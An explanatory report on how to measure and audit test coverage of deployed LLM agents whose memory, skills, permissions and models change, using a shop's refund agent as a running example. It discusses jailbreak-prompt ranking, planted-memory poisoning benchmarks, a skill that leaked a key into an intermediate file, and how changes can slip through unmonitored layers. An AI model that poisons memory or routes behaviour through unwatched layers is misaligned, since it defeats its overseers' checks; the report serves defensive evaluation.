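The study's clearest result is that harmless prompts, which add nothing to a safety test, raised the neuron measures more than anything else did but hardly changed RACC. This is a reason to distrust any coverage score that rises whenever the inputs become more varied.

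RACC is less consistent in scoring successful jailbreaks higher than ordinary harmful prompts. On SorryBench with the model Vicuna-7B, successful jailbreaks raised the score by 7.63% and ordinary harmful prompts raised it by 7.62%. In a more practical test, the researchers used coverage to choose which attack prompts to try first from a pool in which 70% had failed. The first half of the batches contained between 110 and 115 successful attacks with RACC's scores and 89 with the neuron measures. The models tested are small and mostly old. An operator who rents a model also cannot read its activations.

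An agent's activations can capture parts of its state that a list of variables omits. A note in memory that reaches the prompt changes the activations, even if nobody thought of memory as something to cover. Whether a coverage score reflects that change depends on the directions it uses. RACC takes its directions from harmful prompts, so there is no particular reason to expect them to respond to a note about photos of broken lamps.

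Wei and colleagues measured this dependence by building calibration sets from only two of ten categories of harm, then scoring suites of 100 prompts that also covered two categories each. Suites that shared one category with the calibration set scored 10.1% lower than those that shared both, and suites that shared neither scored 25.1% lower. The researchers reasonably present this as evidence that RACC measures the subjects it was set up to measure. The result also means that a suite can score lower just because its subject was missing from the 100 calibration prompts.

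### Variables left out of the abstraction

Any score that relies on a state abstraction depends only on which class a state belongs to, so replacing a state with another from the same class does not change the score. If the abstraction does not include memory, an agent's memory can fill with 400 notes without lowering the score.

Suppose the shop defines a state by which of four tools the agent called last and which of three permission settings is in force. That makes 12 classes, and the shop's 200 tests reach each of them often enough. The shop then adds memory to the abstraction, with the three classes used above (no notes, ordinary notes, and an exemption). There are now 36 classes, but every test starts with an empty memory and no test writes to it.

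| Score | Memory left out | Memory included |
|---|---|---|
| Share of classes reached | 12 of 12, or 100% | 12 of 36, or 33% |
| Blind-spot mass | 0% | 30% |
| AgentAssay's formula, $\lambda=12$ | 63% | 63% |
| AgentAssay's formula, $\lambda$ raised to 36 | – | 28% |

The first two scores change once the abstraction includes memory. Bhardwaj's score does not, because its formula counts only the classes reached, and that number is still 12. The score falls only if the developer also raises $\lambda$. State coverage has a similar weakness, because its denominator leaves out the lines of a tool's code that are on a supplier's server.

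Someone who wants a good score thus has a reason to leave variables out. But adding them doesn't guarantee a better measure. On a fixed log, a finer abstraction can never reduce blind-spot mass, because each observation shares its class with no more observations than before. An irrelevant variable therefore can't reduce the number, although Pal and Bhattacharya suggest it might. But it can inflate the number. If they had added the day of the week, a pair with 4,000 examples spread evenly over five working days would have become five pairs with 800 examples each, and all 4,000 decisions would have counted as blind at the threshold of 1,000.

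The useful variables are those that change what the agent does, and it takes experiments to identify them. Nobody has shown that the weekday changes what a refund agent does, so the shop can probably leave it out. Experiments by Dabas and colleagues showed that memory does change what an agent does.

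## How can one test whether an evaluation would notice a change in state?

The method that Dabas and colleagues used to test an agent can also test an evaluation. A developer changes one state variable, reruns the suite, and checks whether the score changes by more than it does between two runs of the unchanged agent. If it does not, perhaps no test reached the altered variable, or the change did not affect the agent's behavior, or the agent behaved differently and the scoring missed it. High coverage can rule out only the first explanation.

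### Reaching a fault and noticing it

Software engineers disagree about how well coverage predicts the number of faults that tests catch. For *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and measured how many planted faults each suite caught. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was only low to moderate. In 2020 Yiqun Chen, Rahul Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, replied that experimenters should not hold the number of tests fixed. Developers raise coverage by adding tests, so comparing only suites of equal size removes part of the effect.

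The 2020 study measured how well tests detect real faults, whereas Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutation testing. In this method, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one test that passed on the original program fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

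For example, the tests with refunds of 60 and 150 dollars gave the refund agent's approval check full branch coverage. Both would still pass on a mutant that requires approval at 100 dollars or more, rather than only above 100. Only a test with a refund of exactly 100 dollars detects that mutant.

In the ten open-source agents that Xiong and colleagues studied, the developers' tests caught an average of 33.60% of the mutants (deliberately introduced faults) in the code that depends on the model's output. The scores ranged from 3.58% for RD-Agent to 70.94% for Kimi Code. The tests never ran 38.36% of the mutants, and they ran another 25.92% without catching them. If these are shares of all mutants, as they appear to be, the tests caught only a little over half of the mutants they ran.

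The results give each side of the dispute some support. OpenClaw's and Aider's tests cover similar shares of the model-dependent lines (57% and 54%), but their mutation scores are 53% and 35%. Across all ten agents, however, ranking by line coverage gives the same order as ranking by mutation score, except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Some of this agreement is inevitable, because a test cannot detect a mutation in a line it never runs. Low coverage is therefore good evidence that a suite will miss faults, while high coverage is weaker evidence that it will catch them.

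### Mutating an agent

These mutants alter the harness code. Bhardwaj extends the method to the rest of the agent with twelve operators, which are rules for producing a mutant:

| What changes | Operators |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Replace a key word with a synonym; reorder the instructions; insert irrelevant text; delete an instruction |
| Tools | Remove a tool; reorder the list; put misleading information in a description |
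| Model | Swap in another model of similar ability; use an older or weaker version |
| Context | Cut off part of the input; add irrelevant documents; reorder the documents |

Each operator changes one component, so a tester can trace any difference to that component. The operators cover the refund agent's prompt, tools and model version well. Cutting the context is somewhat like compaction, and adding irrelevant documents is like a poor search of the retrieval index. But no operator adds a false note to the memory store, changes a rule in a skill or raises a spending limit, so the shop would have to write those operators itself.

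The mutation score for an agent is

$$MS=\frac{\text{mutants the suite detects}}{\text{all mutants}-\text{equivalent mutants}}$$

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, as an agent might after someone replaces "summarise" with "condense". No suite could detect it, so it should be excluded when calculating the share of mutants detected. Since nobody can prove that two agents always behave alike, Bhardwaj presumes that a mutant is equivalent if a set number of trials reveals no significant difference. This can inflate the score if the trials use the same tests as the suite under examination. Suppose a suite detects 8 of 20 mutants, and the tester dismisses 10 of the 12 missed ones as equivalent. The score rises from 40% to 80% because the suite failed to detect those 10. The tester should judge equivalence by other means, such as comparing the agents' actions on new cases.

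### Telling a change from chance

An ordinary program gives the same output each time, so any new failure on a mutant is due to the planted fault. An agent's results vary between runs, and Bhardwaj therefore counts a mutant as detected if, on at least one test scenario, any of the following holds:

- the verdict on the agent changes
- the pass rate changes by at least a chosen amount, and the change is statistically significant
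- the distribution of outputs or of some feature of the trace, such as its length, changes significantly

A different verdict from AgentAssay doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has changed. An agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate lies at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive. With 200 runs and a required rate of 85%, 180 successes earn a pass and 179 are inconclusive. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time averages 180 successes in 200 runs, so two batches from it could easily get different verdicts.

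Testing many scenarios adds another source of false detections. If each of 50 independent scenarios has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. Bhardwaj corrects for this when combining scenarios into a release decision, but not in the definition of a detected mutant. A simple safeguard is to include some mutants with no change. If the procedure counts these as detected, its mutation score is too high.

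How many runs a comparison needs depends on the size of the change. Let $p_0$ be the success rate before the change and $p_1$ the rate after it. The approximate number of runs needed for each version is

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)]}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and depend on the errors the tester will accept. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real fall, they are 1.645 and 1.282. A fall from 90% to 80% then requires

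$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,(0.09+0.16)}{0.10^2}\approx 215$$

That is 215 runs before the change and 215 after. With only 30 runs of each version, the shop would notice the fall about 29% of the time. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 88%, would take about 4,200 runs of each version.

Testing one seeded change for each of the refund agent's eight variables against the same 215 baseline runs would take 1,935 runs. Bhardwaj assumes that a complex run with an expensive model costs 5 to 15 dollars, so the full test would cost roughly 10,000 to 29,000 dollars.

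Running the same cases before and after the change can reduce the number of cases needed. If the two results for each case were independent, they would differ in 26% of pairs. In practice, they differ less often because some cases nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail. If they differed in only 12% of pairs, with 11% going from success to failure and 1% from failure to success, about 95 pairs would be enough.

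Sequential testing also reduces the number of runs needed. The tester updates the evidence after every run and stops as soon as it is strong enough to decide either way. If the shop treats the old rate of 90% as known, standard formulas give an average of about 54 runs, whether the rate has stayed the same or fallen to 80%. A worked example in Bhardwaj's paper gives 109 runs for a fixed-size test and 34 for a sequential test when the rate has fallen, but neither number follows from the paper's formulas.

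These methods help little if the change affects few cases. Suppose a planted note makes the agent fail in 1% of cases and has no effect on the rest. The success rate falls from 90% to 89.1%, and distinguishing this drop from chance would take almost 20,000 independent runs of each version. A suite of 299 random cases has a 95% chance of including an affected one, but the extra failure would be hard to tell apart from about 30 ordinary ones. The shop knows which note it planted, so it could write a claim from the customer the note concerns and see the effect in a few runs. This would show that the new case detects the note, but not that the existing suite would.

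### Fingerprints in place of pass rates

A pass rate records only whether each run passed, although the trace may contain dozens of steps. Bhardwaj's behavioural fingerprint keeps more information by turning each trace into 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors, and what the run cost. Hotelling's $T^2$ test then compares the average fingerprints of two batches of runs, accounting for how the numbers vary together. If the refund agent stopped asking for photos, it would send fewer messages and finish in fewer steps, so its fingerprint might change even if it still refunded the right amounts.

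Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints had 86% power, or chance of detecting a real change in behaviour, while pass rates had zero power. The experiment covered four models and three kinds of task, but it included no deliberately introduced regression, and every agent succeeded in 100% of its runs. Because the pass rate never fell, this result does not show how well a pass-rate test would detect a fall.

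It is also unclear whether the fingerprints detected real differences between batches that the paper doesn't describe, or whether the 86% consists largely of false alarms. Comparing two batches from the same unchanged agent would help settle this, since a sound test should raise an alarm in about 5% of such comparisons, but the paper reports none. The paper is also inconsistent, giving 86% in one place and 79% in another for the same method.

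The best result, 94%, came from a version of the method that analysed only stored traces. As Bhardwaj says elsewhere in the paper, such a system cannot detect a regression in a new agent version, because it has no traces from that version. Fingerprints remain a reasonable idea, but this experiment does not show that they detect changes in state that pass rates miss.

### Taking away one memory

A planted change that leaves the score the same might have had no effect on the agent. A tester can check this by comparing what the agent does with and without the change, starting from the same moment. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for single memories. It restores the agent's state from just before an action, including its tools and environment, and lets the agent continue to the end of the task. It then restores the same state, neutralises one of the memories the agent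 had retrieved, and lets the agent continue again.

Neutralising a memory means that a language model rewrites it to remove a suspected harmful instruction while keeping the harmless facts. This is better than deleting the memory, since a deletion would also remove useful information and shorten the prompt. The researchers discard pairs in which the rewriting failed or damaged the harmless content. For each remaining pair they record four things:

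- whether the agent's next action changed, such as its choice of tool or the details it supplied
- whether an attack that had succeeded now failed
- whether a breach of policy disappeared
- whether a task that had failed now succeeded

Recording an agent's actions separately from its outcomes helps show whether an evaluation would notice a change in state. If neutralising a note changes the agent's action but not its score, the note affects behaviour in a way the score doesn't reflect. If neither changes in any test, the suite may not include a situation where the note matters.

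The tester runs each comparison three times and uses the majority result. Both continuations use the same random seed where possible, which removes some of the variation between runs, but some can remain even with majority voting. If an unchanged agent chose a different action in 20% of repeated pairs, at least two of three pairs would differ about 10% of the time. A tester should therefore also compare the original with itself.

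The method takes a lot of compute. With four retrieved memories and three repetitions, one action requires 15 continuations. Pan and colleagues therefore used the reruns to train a smaller model, which estimates a memory's effect from the task, the history so far and the other memories, without rerunning anything. They evaluated it on MINJA, AgentPoison and MPBench, three benchmarks of planted memories.

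In the reruns, only 3% to 11% of retrieved memories had any of the four effects across the benchmarks and three underlying agent models, even though the benchmarks are designed around attacks. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model, the trained detector found 55% to 73% of these memories at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Claude Opus 5, given examples and asked to judge the memories using the same information, found 40% to 56%.

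Most of the detector's warnings can still be false when harmful memories are rare. On MPBench, about 41 of every 1,000 memories mattered. The detector would correctly flag 23 of those and wrongly flag 96 others. An operator could use it to choose which memories to test by rerunning the agent, but not to decide which to delete.

A memory's effect also depends on when the agent retrieves it. The detector performed worse on all three benchmarks when the researchers hid the task history from it. A tester who neutralises a note at one point in one conversation may find no effect, although the same note would have one elsewhere. The benchmarks contain memories planted to cause harm, so the results don't show how well the method would find a harmful note that an agent wrote itself in normal use.

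### Taking away one skill

The same design works for skills, and there is evidence from skills in real use. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes ACES, a system developed at NVIDIA that runs an agent on the same task with and without a particular skill, keeping the model, the harness, the scoring and any supporting skills the same. The difference in score is the skill's lift.

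The researchers obtained 947 scored pairs from 58 skills in four harnesses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.53 without the skill to 0.75 with it. The average increase was 0.213, with a 95% interval of 0.190 to 0.235 after accounting for several cases coming from the same skill.

Some of this lift comes from how the score is calculated. The score averages six measures, and one of them partly depends on whether the agent opened the skill file, which it cannot do when the file is missing. That measure rose by 0.33, more than any other. The accuracy measure also includes a question about whether the agent identified the correct skill. Goal accuracy, which measures whether the agent achieved the user's aim, is probably the fairest of the six, and it rose from 0.47 to 0.69.

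The individual cases show better than the average whether an evaluation would detect a change. The score was higher with the skill in 689 cases, lower in 87 and exactly the same in 171. In those 171 cases (18%), the evaluation would not have detected the deletion of the whole skill. Some of them may be deliberate controls, because Kevin and colleagues recommend including requests that the skill should not handle. In the others, the agent may not have needed the skill, or the scoring may have missed its effect.

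In a separate test, the scoring missed an effect of a public skill for preparing agent transcripts. With the skill, the agent removed a fake password-like key from the final version but left it in an intermediate file. Both outcome measures gave full marks with and without the skill. Only a check of the intermediate files found the key, and only in the run with the skill. This was a single pair of runs, but it shows that a suite can exercise a skill and give it full marks while missing a leak that the skill causes.

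Ratings of the skill files did not predict which skills helped. For 62 of the skills, Kevin and colleagues compared the lift with two ratings of the file, one from fixed rules and one from a judge model. Both correlations were close to zero (−0.02 and −0.03). A reviewer who approves an edit because the file looks well written therefore has little evidence about how the agent will behave.

Lift also depends on the model. When the researchers kept the Codex harness but changed the model, GPT-5.5 still scored high with the skills, but it did so well without them that their measured lift shrank. After a model upgrade, a suite may stop detecting damage to a skill because the agent can now do the test tasks without it. The skill may still matter for harder tasks that the suite doesn't include.

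### Combined changes and real drift

Removing one component at a time can miss changes that only matter together. Suppose the refund agent's memory contains a note exempting a customer from sending photos, but its skill for damaged goods always requires one. The agent follows the skill, so planting the note has no effect. Suppose a colleague then edits the skill to require a photo unless the agent's notes exempt the customer. With no exemptions in memory, that edit has no effect either. With both changes, the agent pays the customer's next claim without a photo.

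Eight variables form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three. Testing one combined change for each pair would take 6,020 more runs, at 215 runs per pair. A shop can reasonably start with pairs in which one variable affects how the agent uses another, such as a skill that refers to notes or a prompt that refers to permissions. Tallam's experiment with the restored prompt file also tested a combination, because the agent had its original instructions but also memories it had gained under different ones.

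Large numbers of components can also interact. In a stress test by Kevin and colleagues, lift was fairly stable when the agent could see one to 20 skills. With 50 skills, only 55% of the runs that included the target skill passed, and the average run took 1,290 seconds, up from 258 seconds with one skill. Testing each skill on its own would have missed this.

Seeded changes may also differ from the changes that occur in use. Bhardwaj offers a formula that connects the two. If a suite has mutation score $\tau$, its chance of detecting a real regression of size $\delta$ is at least

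$$\tau\,(1-e^{-\delta/\delta_0})$$

where $\delta_0$ depends on the average effect of the planted changes. A suite with a mutation score of 0.8 would have at least a 51% chance of noticing a regression of size $\delta_0$. But the formula assumes that tests which detect simple faults also detect the complex faults that contain them. Engineers have good evidence for this in ordinary code, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that nobody has tested it at scale for agents.

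Even for harness code, a better mutation score does not guarantee that tests will find real bugs. Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, a test generator that improved the mutation score of all ten agents but missed most of the old bugs they tried it on. They warn that planted faults may not fully represent real ones.

The shop could also use changes from its own history, for example by running the suite with the memory stores from March and April. These differ by 400 real notes, many of them too minor for anyone to think of planting. But if the score stays the same, the shop cannot tell whether the notes made no difference or the suite failed to detect their effect. With a planted exemption, it knows in advance that the agent should still ask for a photo and can check whether it does. The shop therefore needs both kinds of test. When the real notes leave the score unchanged, it can compare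 the agent's actions under the two stores to see whether the notes had any effect.

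## How would one audit the coverage of a deployed agent?

A developer audits an agent's coverage by comparing what changes in the deployed agent with what its logs record and its tests detect. The comparison includes runs with planted and real changes, but the developer first has to know what is changing and how often.

The closest published guidance concerns military agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) collects 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and examines what each practice assumes about the system under test. A common assumption is that a test result stays valid until someone declares a change to the system. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval group and passes it from one watch to the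 next, along with its own inferences, which it doesn't distinguish from observations. The agent's behaviour comes to depend on material that did not exist when it was tested, but its version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test.

Richard and colleagues suggest several remedies but tested none. They warn that classified programmes may already include some of what the public documents lack. Other researchers have tried parts of an audit in experiments. Combining these parts into one procedure is an inference, as is most of the detail for the refund agent.

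| Step | Published basis | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the state variables | Gertler and colleagues' functions of a harness; Ding and colleagues' survey of persistent state | That the list is complete |
| 2. Save copies of the state and compare them | Huang and colleagues saved an agent's notes after every task | Doing this for every variable in a live service |
| 3. Match each variable to the logs and tests that register it | Kim and Lee matched a task's obligations to its scoring rules | Applying the method to state |
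| 4. Run tests from a copy of the deployed state and from a clean start | Huang and colleagues ran tasks with notes kept and with notes cleared | Using notes about real customers |
| 5. Seed changes | Bhardwaj's mutation operators; Pan and colleagues' reruns with one memory neutralised | Extending them to skills and permissions |
| 6. Choose the changes that trigger a new evaluation | Proposals by Richard and colleagues | The thresholds |

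### Counting the refund agent's changes

The shop begins with the refund agent's eight variables and decides what counts as one change. It might count each edit to the prompt file, a tool, a skill or a permission, each note the agent writes, edits or deletes, each compaction summary, and each entry that someone adds to the retrieval index or alters. An invented but plausible week could look like this:

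| State variable | Changes in the week | Recorded | Exercised | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt file | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tools | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skills | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memory store | 120 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compaction summaries | 300 | No | No | No |
| Retrieval index | 70 | No | No | No |
| Permissions | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Model version | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| **Share of the 8 variables** | | 75% | 50% | 25% |
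| **Share of the 500 changes** | | 26% | 25.6% | 0.6% |

The shop records six of the eight variables (75%), but those six account for only 130 of the week's 500 changes (26%). In the last column, the tests check a quarter of the variables but only three of the 500 changes.

The second row of percentages looks more realistic because it accounts for how often each variable changes, but it depends heavily on what counts as a change. Most summaries disappear when the conversation ends, so the shop could reasonably leave them out. That would reduce the total to 200 changes and raise the recorded share from 26% to 65%, although the shop would be logging nothing new. Adding one test customer whose claim would expose a bad exemption from photos would raise the checked share from 0.6% to 24.6%, because memory would then count as checked, even though the test detects only one of many kinds of bad note.

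Neither count measures how much each item matters. The two permission changes make up 0.4% of the week's total, but one of them might raise the limit on unapproved refunds from 100 dollars to 1,000. A note that exempts a customer from sending photos counts the same as each of the other 119 changes to memory. The provider did not replace the model version that week, so it adds nothing to the count of changes, and the shop could stop logging it and still report 26%.

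It is more useful to ask, for each variable, what harm a single plausible change could do at worst and whether any test would detect it. The answer is a judgement, as Pal and Bhattacharya's risk weights were. For the refund agent, the two permission changes and the memory store would probably rank above the 70 index entries. The shop can then publish the whole table and its reasons, which are more informative than any of the six percentages.

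### Comparing saved copies

Suppose the shop saves a copy of every variable each Monday and compares it with the previous one. The comparison misses anything that changed and changed back between copies. If a manager raised the refund limit on Tuesday and restored it on Thursday, both Monday copies show 100 dollars. A log of changes would contain both edits. But if a colleague corrects a note directly in the database, the log misses the change and the comparison catches it.

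The shop can check the two records against each other. If the memory store held 1,000 notes on the first Monday, and the log shows 110 notes added and 10 deleted, the second copy should contain 1,100 notes. If it contains 1,101, one note arrived by a route the log does not cover. The shop should compare the text of the notes as well as their number, since an unlogged edit leaves the number unchanged.

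To cover the two unrecorded variables, the harness would have to save each summary together with the history it replaced. Covering the retrieval index would require saving a copy of its entries and running a fixed set of searches every week, because a new ranking rule can change what the agent reads without changing any entry.

At half a minute per note, a reviewer could read a week's 120 memory changes in an hour. The reviewer would spot a blatant exemption but could easily approve a harmless-looking sentence that affects the agent's decisions.

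### Reconciling memory with a permanent log

Comparing this Monday's notes with last Monday's also doesn't show whether last Monday's were right. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fixed reference to check them against. In its design, called SSGM, the agent has one store of working notes, which it can edit, and a second store that logs the original interactions. Software can add entries to this log but can't change or remove them.

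The agent reaches both stores through other software. This software rejects any proposed note that contradicts a set of protected facts. When the agent searches its notes, the software withholds those that the current user may not see or that have gone unused for too long. It also periodically checks the working notes against the log and corrects the notes.

The last step addresses errors that build up through rewriting. Lam and colleagues give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. After several rounds of summarising, the note records a love of very spicy food, and the agent recommends ghost pepper wings. The refund agent's exemption could arise in the same way. A customer writes that her camera is broken, so she can't send a photo this time. The agent notes that she can't send photos, and in a later summary this becomes a rule that she never needs to send one, although the log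 still contains the words "this time".

Lam and colleagues measure such drift as the distance in meaning between the notes $M$ and a true reference $K$:

$$\delta(M,K)=1-\text{sim}\big(E(M),E(K)\big)$$

Here $E$ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sim measures how similar two such lists are. If each rewriting adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, the total error after $T$ rewritings is at most $T\epsilon$. With a correction after every $N$ rewritings, the total is at most about $N\epsilon$, plus any error the correction leaves. If all 120 changes made to the refund agent's memory each week were rewritings, the total after a year would be at most $6{,}240\,\epsilon$ without corrections and roughly $120\,\epsilon$ with weekly corrections.

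This result assumes that the correction works, which is what an operator would most like to know. Lam and colleagues ran no experiment, though they suggest how others might test the design. The measure is also poorly suited to the refund agent, because one altered note among 400 would hardly change the meaning of the whole store. The log is evidence of what a customer wrote, but it can't show whether the customer's claim was true.

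The check on new notes would stop the exemption only if the protected facts included the rule about photos. If the shop protects many facts, though, the check may reject legitimate updates, such as a customer's change of address, a risk Lam and colleagues acknowledge. They also expect the checks to slow the agent down and suggest doing some of the work in the background.

A permanent log of conversations is a privacy problem. EU data protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, and an unalterable log is designed to prevent erasure. Lam and colleagues treat privacy as a matter of who may read a record, and they give no procedure for deleting one from the log. The weekly copies add to the problem because each one repeats the same customers' details.

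The shop can reduce the conflict without giving up the audit. It could encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key and destroy the key when the customer asks for erasure. The log would stay intact, but those entries would be unreadable. A lawyer would need to judge whether this counts as erasure. The shop could also delete the weekly copies after a few months and keep only the counts and test results. For test runs, it could replace names and addresses with invented ones, as long as it uses the same replacements throughout, because a note about one customer has no effect if the test customer has a different name.

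It would also help to label each note with its source when the agent writes it. Richard and colleagues recommend such labels for tracing a change in behaviour to the note that caused it, and report that operators rarely keep them. The refund agent's operators could also use the labels to find every note that derives from a customer's message, whether the customer wants it erased or the note is wrong. They would then have to test the correction. The test should include a resumed session, because an old summary may restore the deleted exemption when the customer resumes last week's conversation.

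### Two starting points

Testing an agent from a clean start and testing a copy of its deployed state provide different information, and comparing the results is often the most informative part of an audit. Richard and colleagues propose keeping a frozen twin, a copy of the agent exactly as the testers approved it. The operator regularly gives the twin a sample of the deployed agent's inputs and measures how far the two have diverged.

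The shop can freeze the prompt, skills, permissions and starting memory, and it can save a copy of the retrieval index. It can't freeze a rented model or a tool on a supplier's server, so rerunning the twin later can show whether changes to those have affected performance. Suppose the approved agent succeeded in 90% of 215 runs in April. In June the twin succeeds in 80%, and an agent with the deployed state succeeds in 65%. The twin still has April's prompt and notes, so its ten-point fall probably comes from the provider or a supplier. The other 15 points come from state that has built up since April. The split is approximate, since the new model may perform poorly with notes that the old one would have handled well.

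These runs need a dummy payment system so nobody receives a second refund. They also need a simulated customer, because the twin may ask for a photo that the real customer was never asked for, and the recorded conversation would contain no reply.

The twin also gives the shop a partial check on a provider that won't reveal its state. If the provider returns only a general model name, the coverage table's "Yes" for the model version is generous, as is the count of zero changes. An auditor could fairly enter "No", which would lower the recorded share of variables to 62.5%. The shop can ask in its contract for dated versions, notice of changes and continued access to the old version. If the provider refuses, a fall in the twin's score is still a sign that something has changed, though the shop can't tell what. The shop can use the same approach to test the effect of encrypted summaries it can't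 read.

Cost is a more serious objection to frequent testing than to recording. Running 215 cases from each of two starting points takes 430 runs. At Bhardwaj's assumed price of 5 to 15 dollars for a complex run, each round of testing would cost 2,150 to 6,450 dollars. That is hard to justify every week for an agent whose refunds are mostly under 100 dollars. A short refund conversation should cost far less, and at ten cents a run the total would be 43 dollars. A shop with a small budget could record everything weekly, run both starting points monthly, and seed changes only in the variables where a bad change would cost the most.

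### When to test again

A monthly schedule is too slow if someone triples the refund limit on the second day. Richard and colleagues therefore suggest three additions to the usual retest after a software release, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. An operator can set rules for which test results remain valid after a declared update, approve a limited range of changes in advance, or require new approval when the agent's behaviour moves beyond a set range. They add that if an operator can't obtain evidence, it should at least set conditions under which the old evidence expires and name someone responsible for the remaining risk.

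For the refund agent, the triggers might be:

| Trigger | What the shop runs |
|---|---|
| Someone edits the prompt, a skill or a tool | The suite, before the edit goes live |
| The provider returns a new version name, or the twin's score falls | The suite from both starting points |
| Someone raises a permission | Cases just below and just above the new limit |
| The agent writes a note that mentions photos, refunds or exceptions | A claim from the customer concerned |
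| The agent pays 17 or more of 100 damage claims in a week without a photo | The suite from the deployed state, then a comparison of the agent's actions with old and new notes |
| Five weeks pass without a full evaluation | The suite from both starting points |

To set a threshold for behaviour, the shop needs to know how much an unchanged agent varies. Richard and colleagues recommend running the same tasks repeatedly with the model, tools and memory held fixed. Suppose the unchanged agent pays 10% of damage claims without a photo. If the shop handles 100 independent claims a week and sets the threshold at 17 such payments, the agent would reach it by chance in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the true rate rose by three points every week, the agent would probably reach the threshold within four weeks.

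When the alert fires, the shop has to find out whether anything is wrong. The rise may reflect a decision to waive photos for cheap items, in which case the agent is doing what its owner wants. Richard and colleagues make the same point about a military agent that reorders its priorities. From outside, a sensible response to new intelligence can look the same as a misreading of the commander's intent.

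The other triggers are rougher. A search for the word "photo" would miss a note that says to take a customer's word for it. The five weeks come from the recruitment firm that could not explain a rise in its interviewing agent's quality from its change log, and that estimate had a range of one to 21 weeks. The shop would need its own data for a better estimate.

Tallam's simpler rule is to review an agent at the pace of its deepest changing layer, not the one that is easiest to read. This is good advice for an operator who looks only at prompt edits. Taken literally, though, it would tie the refund agent's reviews to changes in the provider's model, the deepest of Tallam's layers that changes. Months might then pass between reviews while the agent's memory changed 120 times a week. The shop should instead base its review schedule on the fastest-changing variable that can do serious harm.

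A harder objection is that people and software adapt to an audit. Tallam warns that closely monitored layers become "performance surfaces", which look stable while the same change in behaviour comes through a layer that nobody monitors. This can happen even when everyone has good intentions. If every prompt edit requires a review and two days of tests, a busy colleague may instead put a new instruction on a help page, knowing that the agent will retrieve it. The prompt file then looks stable although the agent is following a new instruction. Tallam argues for this effect but does not measure it, so it is unclear how often it occurs.

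The shop can make such a move easier to notice by counting changes to all eight variables, including those it doesn't test. If prompt edits fall and new index entries rise in the same month, the shop has reason to read those entries. It can also examine one rarely watched variable each month, chosen at random, and withhold some test cases from the people who write the skills. Scoring a random sample of live conversations also helps because a bad refund lowers the agent's score whichever variable caused it.

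### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems for the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and safety components of products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. An agent that interviews and assesses job applicants probably belongs to the first group, while a shop's refund agent probably belongs to neither.

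Three of the Act's articles are relevant to an agent's changing state. Article 12 of the 2024 text requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks and substantial modifications. It does not mention an agent's memory or summaries. A provider could read it as requiring an ordinary event log, which often won't contain enough information to identify a modification that consists of accumulated notes.

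Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. This exception resembles the pre-approved changes that Richard and colleagues suggest. For example, the provider of an interviewing agent might specify which kinds of notes the agent may keep and how far its scores may move. But it is debatable whether an agent "continues to learn" if its memory grows while its weights stay fixed.

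Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, keeps the requirement for a written monitoring plan and gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template. The template could specify whether providers have to monitor stored state or only results.

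The amendment also postponed the main duties because the technical standards that providers need were late. Under *Article 113* of the amended Act, the postponed part, which includes Article 12, applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those in Annex I. Articles 43 and 72 are outside that part and apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. But they concern only high-risk systems, which are defined in the postponed part, so they will probably have little practical effect before the later dates.

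Regulators will have some power over companies that refuse to expose state. The European Union now lets the Commission's AI Office order access to the AI systems it supervises, demand explanations of them, and make companies retain data and documents. An order to retain data could conflict with a customer's request to erase it, so an operator would need to know which takes priority. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. A coding agent from the company that trained its model could fall into the first group. The refund agent would not, because the shop built it on another company's model. Customers don't get these powers, so a shop that wants to know when its provider changes the model still has to negotiate for that in its contract.
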